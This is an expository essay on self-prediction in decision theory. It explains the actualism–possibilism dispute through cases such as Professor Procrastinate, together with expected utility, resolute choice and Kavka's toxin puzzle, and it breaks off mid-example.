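# Self-prediction and the choice of options in decision theory

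## The problem: knowing that you will probably not follow through

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the acts open to her, given her beliefs and values. The acts that a decision theory ranks are her options. Some of her beliefs are about herself. She may know, for example, that she puts off dull work or abandons diets. A self-prediction is a belief about what one will freely do that is based on evidence, such as one's past record, and not on a decision. Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should do with such beliefs, and in particular about whether an act that she could perform, but expects not to, still counts as one of her options.

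The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper that the student will present as a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and reviews it, the student will receive a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and receive a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't review it, the student will receive no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to write it.

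Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if Procrastinate agrees to write the review and does, 6 if she declines, and 0 if she agrees but doesn't write it. The case is then a small decision tree. On Monday, she chooses whether to agree or decline. Declining ends the tree, but if she agrees, she chooses a week later whether to write the review. No chance event comes between these choices, and nobody else has a choice to make, so any uncertainty on Monday is about what Procrastinate herself will choose.

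### Expected utility and the set of options

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, lists three inputs that the standard theory of rational choice requires: probabilities, utilities (numbers for how much the agent values each outcome) and a set of options. At a roulette table all three are plain, since the symmetry of the wheel fixes the probabilities, the payoffs fix the utilities and the rules of the game fix the available bets. The theory combines them in a formula for the expected utility of an act A:

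EU(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) × U(Oᵢ)

Here the Oᵢ are the possible outcomes, P(Oᵢ | A) is the agent's probability for Oᵢ supposing she does A, and U(Oᵢ) is the utility of Oᵢ. For each option, she multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the products. She ought to choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose that Procrastinate's options on Monday are "agree" and "decline". Let q be her follow-through probability, the probability that she will write the review given that she agrees. Agreeing has an expected utility of 10q + 0(1 − q), or 10q, and declining has an expected utility of 6, so she should agree only if q is above 0.6. If she has finished one review in five and estimates q from that record, q is 0.2, agreeing has an expected utility of 2, and she should decline.

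If "agree and review" is added to the list as a single option, its expected utility is 10, whatever Procrastinate's record. Supposing that she agrees and reviews, the probability that she agrees and fails to review is zero, so q drops out of the sum. Hedden makes the general point that an act's expected utility takes no account of the chance that the agent will try to do it and fail. In his example, a hiker named Jane doubts that she can ford a raging creek, but fording it has the highest expected utility because the calculation supposes that she gets across. Procrastinate's case is similar, except that she doubts her future will rather than her strength. Her probabilities and utilities are the same under both lists of options, yet she should decline under the first and agree under the second.

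The expected utility formula can't determine which list is right, because it can be applied to any proposition. Hedden gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, which has a very high expected utility even though there is no sense in which anyone ought now to bring it about. A theorist therefore has to narrow the set of propositions on grounds outside the formula before "maximize expected utility" yields any advice. The cancer cure is easy to exclude, since nobody can change the past, but "agree and review" is harder to exclude because Procrastinate can do it.

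### What makes the case hard

Plenty of failures to follow through raise no puzzle. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, sets out four conditions under which the difficulty is clearest:

- The best course of action involves doing several things over a span of time.
- It is up to the agent whether she completes that course. No external obstacle or pathological compulsion stands in her way, and she knows, or is in a position to know, how to do each part.
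- Starting the course and not finishing it is worse than never starting.
- She accepts all of this, or has good reason to.

The problem depends on each of these conditions. If Procrastinate agreed and reviewed at the same instant, she would have no time to change her mind, so White sets simultaneous cases aside. If a compulsion were going to stop her from writing, "agree and review" would not be up to her. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, stresses that the professor has "a vice, not a compulsion". If an abandoned review did the student no more harm than a refusal, and so was worth 6, agreeing would have an expected utility of 10q + 6(1 − q), which is never below 6, and she could agree without risk. If she had no idea of her own habits, she would have no prediction to take into account.

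On Monday, Procrastinate cannot write the review next week by any single act, so the claim that she "can" write it needs a careful definition. *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (Goldman 1976), which Smith published under her former name, gives a step-by-step one. An agent is now able to do a later act if there is a sequence of acts such that she is able to do the first, would be able to do the second if she did the first, and so on until she reaches the later act. In Goldman's example, an agent can buy a Coke from a vending machine five minutes from now because she can get up, then walk to the machine, then put in a quarter. By this definition, Procrastinate is able on Monday to agree and review. The parties to the dispute can accept this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they disagree about which of the acts an agent can perform are relevant options for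 her. A finer account of what she can do would not settle that disagreement.

### Three separate questions

Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to agree on Monday, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could carry out, whether or not she would carry it out. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would turn out best given what she would freely do afterwards. In their 1986 defence of actualism, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter distinguish evaluating options from selecting the right set of options to evaluate. Deciding how to evaluate "agree" therefore does not settle whether "agree and review" is also one of her options on Monday.

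White contrasts two broad approaches to how much weight a person should give the prediction that she will not follow through. On the first, the likelihood that she will freely do something later has no place in her own deliberation, even if it is useful to an onlooker. On the second, it enters the expected-utility calculation like any other probability. A more drastic use of self-prediction is option restriction, in which a person leaves an act out of the options she ranks because she predicts that she will not carry it out.

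Weighing and restricting can lead to opposite choices. If q stays at 0.2 but the value of a finished review rises from 10 to 100, an agent who weighs the prediction values agreeing at 20 and agrees. An agent who has removed finishing the review from her options considers only failure if she agrees, so she values agreeing at 0 and declines. She would decline however much the review was worth, whereas a high enough value can outweigh a low probability, so dropping an option needs more justification than doubting that one will carry it out.

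Both uses assume that Procrastinate can have a probability for her own conduct. Some philosophers deny that an agent can have an act credence, which is a probability for an act she is currently deciding whether to do. If they are right, it matters exactly which of her acts the denial covers.

### Choosing now and choosing later

Someone lying in bed, wondering whether to get up, judges that she will probably stay there. White argues that this judgment cannot help her decide. If she took it as a reason to get up, and was moved by it, she would have to revise the probability, which would remove the reason. This argument does not apply to someone who is deciding whether to telephone her mother on Mother's Day, and who predicts from long experience that she herself will say something hurtful once they are talking. She is now deciding whether to call, and her prediction is about a choice she will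 face during the call.

On Monday, Procrastinate is in a position like the caller's. She is deciding whether to agree, and q concerns a choice she will make a week later. When she sits down with the paper a week later, writing the review has become the act she is deciding on, and the same estimate is now like the one made in bed.

Goldman builds this passage of time into statements about what a person ought to do. She imagines a teacher, "a confirmed procrastinator", who has promised students a list of paper topics for Wednesday and arrives without one. If "ought" implies "can", it is false on Wednesday that the teacher ought to hand out the list, because there is no list. But the teacher has plainly done something wrong. Goldman therefore gives each "ought" two dates, one for when it holds and one for the act. On Tuesday night, while there was still time to prepare the list, it was true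 that the teacher ought to provide it on Wednesday. Options need dates in the same way, because an act may be open to Procrastinate as of Monday but not as of the following Monday.

### The facts and the agent's evidence

People also use "ought" in an objective sense, which depends on the actual circumstances and consequences, and a subjective sense, which depends on the agent's beliefs about them. Goldman describes a doctor who gives penicillin for pneumonia to a patient with an undetected allergy. The doctor's action is objectively wrong but subjectively right. Expected utility fits the subjective sense because its probabilities are the agent's own. Hedden regards the subjective sense as the one that can guide action, because people are typically in a position to know what they subjectively ought to do.

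The two verdicts can differ about one's own future conduct just as they do about allergies. Suppose Procrastinate's record supports a q of 0.2, but a trip has been cancelled, which she has not yet heard, and she will have an empty week in which she would write the review. Given all the facts, she does best to agree, which yields 10 rather than 6. Given her evidence, she does best to decline, which has an expected value of 6 rather than 2. A self-prediction bears directly only on the evidence-based verdict. The objective verdict depends on what she would do, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

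Writers on the case have mostly discussed the objective "ought", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same issues arise for the subjective "ought". They have also usually assumed that there is a definite fact about what Procrastinate would freely do if she agreed. The 2023 paper *Probabilism* drops that assumption and uses probabilities of her later choices instead. Baker stipulates that Procrastinate knows everything relevant, so that the two senses of "ought" agree. White asks what an agent ought to do given her information about how she is likely to act, using the "ought" that normally ends deliberation. Of these approaches, White's best fits someone who is deciding on Monday with only her track record to go on.

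### Where the question came from

The philosophical debate grew out of a technical dispute about utilitarianism, the view that one ought to do whatever brings about the most good. In *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968), Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that the view contradicts itself. Suppose the best thing a teacher can do is open the window and shut the door. If he ought to do both, he ought to do each. But under utilitarianism an act is obligatory only if it produces more good than every alternative, so each of the two acts must produce more good than the other, which is impossible. Lars Bergström replied that the two acts are compatible and so are not alternatives in the relevant sense. Their exchange continued into the 1970s, and much of it concerned which acts a utilitarian should compare.

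Others tried to remove the contradiction by attaching times to the acts. Harold Zellner showed in 1972 that this was not enough, using a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tom would do best to commute to campus and teach his classes. If he commuted, however, he would skip them, which is the worst outcome. Staying away and lending his car to a couple for a date falls in between. Commuting is therefore part of the best course, even though staying away would have a better result. Procrastinate's case has the same structure.

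Goldman then showed how easily a principle for future acts can require a combination of acts that nobody can perform. Her character Jones can go to the office, where she could cast the deciding vote for a worthwhile motion, or stay at home and prepare lectures. If she went in, she would skip the meeting and give a troubled student disastrous advice. Suppose we judge each act by comparing its results with those of every other act now open to Jones for the same time. Staying home would have better results than going to the office, so she ought to stay home. Voting for the motion would have better results than anything else she could do at that later hour, so she also ought to vote for it, which she cannot do from home.

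Economists had reached a related problem earlier, in work on sequential choice, the theory of decisions made in several steps. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered people whose preferences among plans change over time. He proposed a strategy of consistent planning, which is to choose the best plan among those you will actually be willing to carry out. Economists now call such changes of mind "dynamic inconsistency". Shefrin (2025) gives the example of a person who puts a task off until tomorrow and, when tomorrow comes, puts it off again. In the 1990s the philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier questioned whether rationality requires an agent to settle for a worse course of action because of what will seem most attractive to her later.

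## The view that whatever you could do remains an option

Possibilists count "agree and review" as one of Procrastinate's options on Monday because she is able to do it, and they give no weight to her prediction about next week. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal defended early versions of this view in their replies to Castañeda, before it had a name. Patricia Greenspan, Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman have since defended it.

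### What possibilism requires of Procrastinate

On the standard definition of possibilism, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person ought to do an act if and only if she can do it and it belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. The series covers the rest of her life because a course that looks best up to Friday may leave her badly placed on Saturday. Possibilists rank only these lifelong series by their value. Whether she ought to do a single act, such as agreeing, depends on whether it belongs to the best series, so she may have to do it even if what would follow is bad.

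In Procrastinate, if nothing she does after next week makes a difference, the best of the three courses she can carry out is to agree and then review. By the definition, she ought to agree on Monday and review next week, because each act is part of that course. What she would do after agreeing doesn't affect this conclusion, so she ought to agree even if the probability that she would follow through were 0.01 rather than 0.2.

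Feldman puts the view in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. A world is accessible to a person at a time if she can still bring it about. She ought to see to something if it happens in some accessible world that is better than every accessible world where it doesn't. On Monday, the best world accessible to Procrastinate is one in which she agrees and reviews. Once she declines, she can no longer reach that world, and the best world still accessible determines what she ought to do from then on. Possibilists therefore take account of failures she has already committed and disregard only those she could still avoid.

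Zimmerman has adapted the view so that it does not depend on utilitarianism or on knowing how things will turn out. One version ranks worlds by a general moral value that need not be the amount of good they contain. A later version uses the expected value of the acts a person can intentionally perform. For example, if the student might withdraw from the job search, that chance lowers the expected value of writing the review. An expected-value theory can therefore be possibilist, as long as it counts everything Procrastinate can do as an option, however unlikely she is to do it.

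### The case for possibilism

Zimmerman's main argument is that a person's obligations depend on what she can control. Procrastinate controls whether she agrees and, if she does, whether she writes the review. If she declined because she would not have written it, she would be citing her own future choice as the reason she had no duty to help. Possibilists' main complaint against actualism is that it lets her off too easily by accepting this reason.

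Possibilism also fits the principle that if you ought to do both A and B, then you ought to do A and you ought to do B. If Procrastinate ought to agree and review, it seems odd to deny that she ought to agree. Under possibilism the principle always holds, because if two acts together are part of the best course, so is each act. Possibilism also removes the contradiction that Castañeda found. The teacher ought to open the window and ought to shut the door because both acts belong to the best course, and neither has to produce more good than the other.

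A third attraction is that the view captures the plainest reading of the idea that people ought to bring about the best outcome they can. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, suggest that this is why consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, often assume the view without saying so. They add that possibilist advice is stable over time. If Procrastinate does as she ought on Monday, the plan she ought to have made for next week is still the one she ought to follow when that week comes.

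These arguments have limits. In *What's wrong with possibilism*, Woodard warns against relying on intuitions about the logic of "ought", because a good logic must fit the reasons people have for acting and cannot settle what those reasons are. Possibilists can also be lenient about bad character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case from Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson in which Apathetic Andy could spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and could give to charity tomorrow either way. The two plans would be equally good, but he will in fact give only if he reads Singer. Since he *could* give after playing games, a possibilist has to permit the games, even though they will make him more selfish and the charity will get nothing.

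### Three objections

Critics most often object that acting on a possibilist obligation can bring about the worst outcome. In Goldman's example, she can buy her sister a record or a book for her birthday, and her sister would prefer the record. But if Goldman buys the record, she will like it so much that she keeps it, and she will have no money left for another present. Although the best course is to buy the record and give it to her sister, Goldman concludes that she ought to buy the book.

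The objection is stronger when more is at stake. In Cohen and Timmerman's main example, Alice is invited to her former partner's wedding. Going and staying sober is worth 20, declining and working on a paper is worth 15, and going and getting drunk is worth −20. If she accepted, she would get drunk. Someone who took this prediction into account would value accepting at 20q − 20(1 − q), where q is now the probability of staying sober, and would accept only if q were above 0.875. A possibilist holds that Alice ought to accept even if q is close to zero. If she would also drive home drunk and kill three pedestrians, the possibilist still holds that she ought to accept, because the deaths make the worst course worse but don't change which course is best.

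According to Woodard, possibilists can reply that what a person would do matters a great deal, but to a different question. If Alice goes and gets drunk, they can say she acted wrongly because she ought to have gone and stayed sober. The fact that she would get drunk is relevant to that failure but does not change her obligation to accept.

Woodard calls this a good reply but thinks a comparison with rule consequentialism weakens it. Rule consequentialists hold that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if people generally followed them, so they too can require someone to do her part in a good pattern when others will not do theirs. But the leading versions of their theory make an exception when following the rule would lead to disaster. Possibilists make no such exception for a person's own lapses, so they need to explain why a stricter rule should apply to her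 conduct than to other people's. Zimmerman's point about control gives them a reason to treat the two differently, but it is less clear that it justifies ignoring her lapses however bad the results.

A second objection concerns advice. A friend who knew Procrastinate well would surely advise her to decline. Goldman argues that people should apply the same standard to themselves. You might advise a politically radical friend against a job at a university whose social climate would turn her into a conservative elitist. Goldman says it would be irresponsible to ignore the same weakness in yourself if you were considering the job.

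Feldman replies that giving advice is an act, and that the adviser also ought to do the best she can. If Procrastinate will not write the review whatever her friend says, the best the friend can do is to get her to decline. It may therefore be right for the friend to tell her that she ought to decline, even though this is false. Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left.

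This reply shows that the best advice need not be true, but it works less well when Procrastinate is advising herself. The friend can influence her choice by telling her something false, but she can hardly influence her own choice with a statement she believes to be false. If she accepts possibilism, she believes that she ought to agree, and Feldman's reply gives her no other conclusion to act on.

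The third objection is that possibilism looks much less plausible when only the agent's own interests are at stake. In an example from Woodard, the best outcome for Smith is to buy a plane ticket and later board the plane. Not buying the ticket is second best, and buying it but not boarding is worst. Smith could board, but he would not. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this fact is irrelevant to whether Smith ought to buy the ticket. Unless prudence and morality differ sharply here, what Procrastinate would later do should also matter to whether he ought to agree.

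Goldman had made the same argument with a choice of contraceptive. A woman's doctor recommends a diaphragm over the pill, but she knows she will sometimes not bother to use one. Since it is important that she avoid pregnancy, she chooses the pill, and Goldman considers this perfectly rational.

Zimmerman denies that morality and prudence differ here. Smith has as much control over boarding when only he would lose out as when a friend at the other end would be disappointed, so in both cases he ought to buy the ticket and board. This makes possibilism consistent, but Zimmerman has to accept that Smith ought to pay for a seat he will leave empty. How much that counts against the view is open to dispute, because philosophers of rational choice have mixed intuitions about prudential cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

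### "Given that you will not review, decline"

Greenspan and Zimmerman have another answer to the worst-outcome objection, which also applies to the plane ticket. They distinguish unconditional obligations, which depend on everything a person can do, from conditional obligations, which are what she ought to do if we suppose something is true. To find a conditional obligation, she sets aside every course of action in which the supposition is false and picks the best of the rest.

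Suppose that Procrastinate will not write the review. That leaves declining (6) and agreeing without reviewing (0), so given that she will not review, she ought to decline. Her unconditional obligation is still to agree and review. Likewise, Smith ought to buy the ticket and board, but given that he will not board, he ought to save his money.

These two claims about Procrastinate would conflict if she could infer from the conditional obligation and the fact that she will not review that she unconditionally ought to decline. A possibilist has to reject that inference. If the student's file were damaged beyond repair, Procrastinate could treat the missing review as a fixed fact and decline. But she can still prevent her own refusal to review, so she can't treat it as fixed.

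The distinction explains why declining is better than agreeing and then failing. It helps Procrastinate less on Monday, when she has to answer the student. Suppose she is sure she will not review. If she acts on her unconditional obligation, the student gets no offer. If she acts on the conditional one, she declines and the student gets the second-rate offer, but she has treated her later choice as settled, just as an actualist would advise. Cohen and Timmerman conclude that conditional obligations make possibilism easier to accept but do not remove the tension between doing one's best and bringing about the worst.

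The view faces a further difficulty when Procrastinate is uncertain whether she will review. If q, her chance of following through, is 0.2, she knows that she ought to agree if she will review and decline if she won't, but she doesn't know which she will do. To decide, she has to weigh the two possibilities, and then her self-prediction affects her choice after all.

Michael McKinsey proposed ranking obligations by level. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his theory, Procrastinate's first obligation is to agree and review, and if she will not do that, she has a second obligation to decline. The ranking is useful for judging how badly someone has acted. Suppose that Ben presses a button that kills three people, when he could have pressed one that kills two, pressed one that kills one, or pressed no button. He has failed in three obligations, but if he had pressed no button,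 he would have had only the first. Whether Procrastinate has a second obligation on Monday likewise depends on what she will do, so she can't use McKinsey's theory to decide which obligation to act on while she is still choosing what to do.

Others give the second kind of advice a separate "ought". Timmerman describes a practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account, so she may have to do something wrong now to keep herself from doing something worse later. In this sense Procrastinate ought to decline, which is usable advice that possibilism alone does not supply.

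Woodard suggests that people drawn to possibilism should talk about reasons rather than obligations. Procrastinate has a reason to agree, because agreeing is part of the best pattern of action she could complete. She also has a reason to decline, because agreeing would in fact leave the student with nothing. Possibilists count only the first reason and actualists only the second, but a moderate can count both. The first reason might be stronger when little is at stake, but the risk of a disaster could outweigh it. Woodard leaves open how to balance the two reasons and how to defend the idea that being part of a good pattern is a reason for an action.

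### Resolute choice

In rational choice theory, the closest counterpart to possibilism is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defend. A resolute chooser compares whole plans at the start and adopts the best one. At each later step she does what the plan requires, even if she would now rank another available act higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that, for Gauthier and McClennen, being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, which does not always mean choosing the individual act that serves them best.

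The appeal of this idea is clearest in cases of temptation, such as Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he is offered $10,000 to move up one setting, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to move up. If he always does, he ends up in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0. A resolute chooser would choose a setting in advance and stop there.

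Michael Bratman, who also defends keeping to plans, adds that a person should consider how she will look back on her choices when the plan is over. Someone who keeps revising the stopping point will regret it, which is a reason not to start revising. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are essential here. A person who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web has to stop browsing in time to finish, but she need not stop at a moment she fixed in advance.

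Resolute choice resembles possibilism in that the agent looks for the best whole course and then does her part in it. But under possibilism, Procrastinate ought to review next week whether or not she planned to, since reviewing will still be worth 10 and not reviewing 0. For a resolute chooser, having adopted a plan is itself a reason to continue, and the plan can require an act that she would otherwise have no reason to do.

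The two views also differ over people who will not follow through. A possibilist's claim about what Procrastinate ought to do is true even if she never does it, whereas resolute choice works only if the chooser keeps to her plan. If she agrees on Monday as the first step of a resolute plan and then puts off the review, the student gets nothing, just as if she had never made the plan. Resolute choice therefore assumes that she can make her later conduct follow her earlier decision.

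### Testing the power to keep to a plan

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, tests this assumption. A billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire would pay her in the morning, and she would keep the money whether or not she drank the toxin. She may not arrange outside incentives or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention.

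Most people would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, the money is already in the agent's account or it isn't, so drinking the toxin can only make her ill. She can see this the night before, so she expects not to drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she presumably cannot intend to drink if she is confident that she won't, and without the intention she gets nothing.

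Gauthier and McClennen conclude that it is rational to drink, because someone who keeps to plans she did well to adopt gets the million and is ill for only a day, while someone who always picks the act that serves her best at the time doesn't get the money. Many philosophers find this conclusion completely counterintuitive. They can grant that it is an advantage to be the sort of person who would drink and still deny that drinking makes sense once the money is in the bank. Bratman's appeal to regret doesn't support drinking either, since a person who has the million and doesn't drink has little to regret.

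The puzzle also distinguishes resolute choice from possibilism. Suppose the person can form the intention at midnight. She can also change her mind the next day, so her best possible course is to form the intention, take the money and not drink. A possibilist who ranked that course first would tell her not to drink, while Gauthier and McClennen would tell her to drink.

The puzzle shows that a person cannot always adopt a plan just because adopting it would be good for her, since she also has to expect that she will carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a superstitious person might easily form the intention to drink, because she fears that taking the money and not drinking would bring bad luck. Her fear gives her a reason to expect that she will drink. Someone who accepts Gauthier's argument and reliably does what she thinks rational could also have a reason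 to expect that she will drink.

Procrastinate's difficulty is different, because when the week of the review comes, she will have every reason to write it and, judging by her record, will probably put it off anyway. Her prediction may even affect what she can honestly say on Monday. Woodard notes that it is unclear whether someone can sincerely agree to do something she knows she will not do. An argument that it is rational to keep to plans would tell her little that she does not already accept. Unless accepting it also changes how she behaves, her chance of finishing the review is still one in five.

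## The view that your later choices are facts to plan around

Unlike possibilists, actualists think that what Procrastinate would do next week affects what she ought to do on Monday. Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel independently developed the first versions of this view in 1976. Jackson and Pargetter gave it a different form in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), and Jackson returned to that form in 2014.

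### What would happen if she agreed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple definition of actualism. A person ought to do an act if and only if she can do it and what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did any alternative at that time. Applying this definition requires counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something were the case. The relevant counterfactual here is that Procrastinate would not write the review if she agreed. Agreeing is therefore worth 0 and declining 6, so she ought to decline. The 10 for a finished review does not affect this result, because she would not finish one whichever answer she gave.

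Adding a detail to the "if" clause can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. Perhaps Procrastinate would not write the review if she agreed to, but would write it if she agreed and told the student to collect it on Friday. For this reason, Jackson and Pargetter count only counterfactuals that describe the circumstances in full.

The later failure can come from ignorance rather than vice. In Goldman's example, Jones would skip the faculty meeting because nobody has told her that an important motion will come up there. She would also give a student disastrous advice, because he would give her the false impression that he was faking his troubles to drop her course late. Goldman still concludes that she ought to stay at home.

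Goldman argues for actualism by pointing out that we already plan around other people's choices. You lock confidential records away because you expect that some students would read them, although every student could leave them alone. If you know that you can't resist reading letters written about you, you should keep away from them for the same reason. A possibilist will answer, as Zimmerman does, that your own conduct is under your control. Goldman replies that you control your later acts no more directly than you control the students'. You can decide today not to read the letters, but you may change your mind tomorrow, so today's decision can at most help to cause tomorrow's restraint. The comparison fits Procrastinate, who often fails to write reviews after deciding to, better than it fits a reliable person, who usually does what she decides to do.

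Some critics find it incoherent to say on Monday that she definitely won't write the review and then, a week later, to treat her as free to write it. Goldman answers with an example of two drivers, Green and White, on a collision course. We take it as fixed that White will swerve right when we ask what Green ought to do, but we treat swerving right as one of several possibilities when we ask what White ought to do. Nobody finds this puzzling with two people, and Goldman sees no reason why it should be puzzling when one person chooses twice.

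### Two verdicts she cannot follow together

The simple definition causes trouble when we apply it to acts of different lengths. On Monday alone, Procrastinate can agree, which would lead to 0, or decline, which would lead to 6, so she ought to decline. But she can also carry out courses of action that run through next week, and one of these, agreeing and reviewing, would lead to 10. She would not in fact write the review if she agreed, but that doesn't change the figure, because this course includes writing it. Nothing else she could do over the same period would lead to more than 6, so by the same definition she ought to agree and review.

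So she ought to decline, and she also ought to do something that begins with agreeing. The conflict is sharper if anyone who ought to do two acts together ought to do each of them, because then she ought to agree and she ought to decline.

Goldman avoids the conflict by taking the choices in order. We start with the acts a person can do immediately and pick the one with the best sequel, given what she would actually do afterwards. We then choose in the same way among the acts that would be open to her at the next moment if she had done the act just picked, and so on. Jones ought to stay at home, then do research for her lectures, then write up her notes. Procrastinate ought to decline. As of Monday, agreeing is wrong, and so is everything that would follow it, including writing the review. If she agrees anyway, we start again next week from her new position, and she ought to write it.

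Sobel reaches the same verdict by ranking whole lives, as possibilists do, but only those a person can secure. She can secure a life if she can do something now after which she would go on to live that life. Procrastinate could live a life in which she writes the review, but whatever she did when answering the student, she would not go on to write it. The best life she can secure is one in which she declines.

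Both repairs depend on denying that Procrastinate ought, as of Monday, to agree and review. Jackson and Pargetter keep that claim and also hold that she ought to decline. They think that what a person ought to do is relative to a set of options. Procrastinate ought to decline when the options are the two answers she can give on Monday, and she ought to agree and review when the options are the courses of action that run through next week. They see incompatible requirements as a problem only when both are relative to the same set. Because they deny that Procrastinate ought to agree, they must also reject the principle that anyone who ought to do two acts together ought to do each of them.

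Jackson and Pargetter also insist that an ethical theory must leave it possible for a person to do everything she ought. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (Chappell 2009) quotes their argument that actualism passes this test. The reason Procrastinate ought to decline is that she would not write the review if she agreed to. If she did agree and then write it, that reason would be false, so it would also be false that she ought to decline, and she would have done everything she ought.

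Chappell points out that this argument fails once her later conduct is only likely. Suppose q is 0.2, and she agrees and writes the review. Agreeing still had the lower expected value on Monday, so she ought to have declined. If she declines instead, she fails to agree and write the review, which she also ought to do. Whatever she does, she fails to do something she ought to do. Chappell's remedy is to keep only the claim that she ought to decline, and to add that it would be good if she defied the odds. This seems better for someone who has only a track record to go on, since she must give the student one answer.

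Relativity to options also causes trouble at a single moment. Jackson and Pargetter, in a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, say that we should settle whether someone ought to do an act by comparing it with what she would do instead. Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, describe a case where this comparison goes badly wrong. A killer named Dexter is in a room with three innocent people and could leave them all alone, but if he did not kill Vince, he would kill Joey and Maria. Killing Vince is better than what he would do instead, so the comparison implies that he ought to kill Vince.

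Cohen and Timmerman call this absurd and compare each act with everything else Dexter could do at the time, including killing nobody. Jackson and Pargetter also make that wider comparison, but only when the question is what he ought to do at that moment. So they can say that he ought to kill nobody, but they must still answer "yes" to "ought he to kill Vince?", and he plainly should not act on that answer.

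### A bad disposition as an excuse

Possibilists' main moral objection to actualism is that it lets people escape a duty by being disposed to neglect it. Douglas Portmore illustrates this with the case of Angry Tony, which Chappell discusses in *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009). If Tony slaps Valerie now, he will vent his anger. If he doesn't, he will later choose to beat his son to a pulp. The beating would be much worse than the slap, so an actualist seems bound to say that Tony ought to slap Valerie. Portmore finds this absurd, because Tony could refrain from hitting anyone.

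Chappell replies that Tony can't now choose to refrain from hitting anyone. He can only choose whether to slap Valerie. If he doesn't, he will later face a choice about his son, and actualists agree that he ought then to hit nobody. But he can't make that later choice now, and if he is going to make it badly, he is now choosing between a slap and a beating. In *Actualism and Complex Actions* (2009), Chappell compares such cases to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each gains more by defecting. The players could both cooperate, but neither can choose that they both do.

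Portmore answered with a version in which Tony has more control. If Tony resolved now to reform, he would keep the resolution and hit nobody, but he knows he won't make it. He will still beat his son unless he slaps Valerie, but only because he has given in to the idea. Chappell responded that resolving to reform is then one of Tony's present options. Tony's best option is to make the resolution and leave Valerie alone, so he ought to do that, even though slapping her without reforming would be better than doing neither. On Chappell's account, Tony has an excuse for slapping Valerie only if nothing else he could do or resolve now would prevent the beating.

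Goldman had made a similar allowance. She imagines having promised to return her students' papers on Wednesday. If she took them home on Tuesday, their poor quality would discourage her and she would watch television. If she took some books home instead, she would do useful research, so she ought to take the books. But if she would leave the papers ungraded only because she has already decided not to grade them, she ought to reverse that decision while she still can, take the papers home and grade them. People can often improve their character too, given time, and Goldman holds that they ought to when it would lead to better conduct.

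Even with these allowances, the view has some unwelcome implications. In another of Goldman's cases, a robber is holding up a pawnshop when a family of six walks in. Unless he murders the owner at once, she will call for help, the family will respond and he will murder all six. Goldman accepts that, given these facts, he ought to murder the owner. Few people would object to his knocking her unconscious if that would prevent the later murders, and Goldman asks why preventing them should count in favour of the blow but not of the killing. Goldman suspects that we resist the conclusion because we imagine the robber being uncertain, and so weighing a certain murder against merely probable ones.

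The excuse looks worse when the person benefits from it. Timmerman and Swenson (2019), in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, describe a woman named Gabi who has exactly $500. If she kept the money until tomorrow, she could use it to save three lives, but she would buy a tablet computer instead, whatever she intended today. She buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow.

An actualist has to permit this, although Gabi, unlike Tony, prevents no harm by it. The verdict depends on her being certain to fail. If there were even a small chance she would relent, keeping the money would give three people some hope and delay getting a tablet by a day. An actualist who weighed probabilities would then very likely tell her to keep it.

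Portmore also argues that if Tony ought to slap Valerie, she has no right that he refrain, which makes it hard to see why he owes her amends. Chappell alters the case so that Tony would be under a compulsion to beat his son unless he slapped her. Even possibilists would then say that he ought to slap her, and he would still owe her amends. So the fact that he owes her amends doesn't show that slapping her was the wrong choice. Goldman's distinction between what people ought to do and what they have an obligation, in the strict sense, to do helps explain why. A security guard has a duty to check the back entrance at eleven, even if he ought to be catching a burglar at the front. Tony can likewise have a duty to Valerie that, all things considered, he ought not to fulfil.

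Cohen and Timmerman raise a different difficulty, about the acts that actualists treat as fixed. Suzy, a sadistic doctor, can cure her patient Sid completely with two shots of one drug or partly with two shots of another. If he gets anything else, he dies. She is in fact going to give him nothing. If she gave him the first shot of the complete cure, she would withhold the second, but if she started the partial cure, she would finish it.

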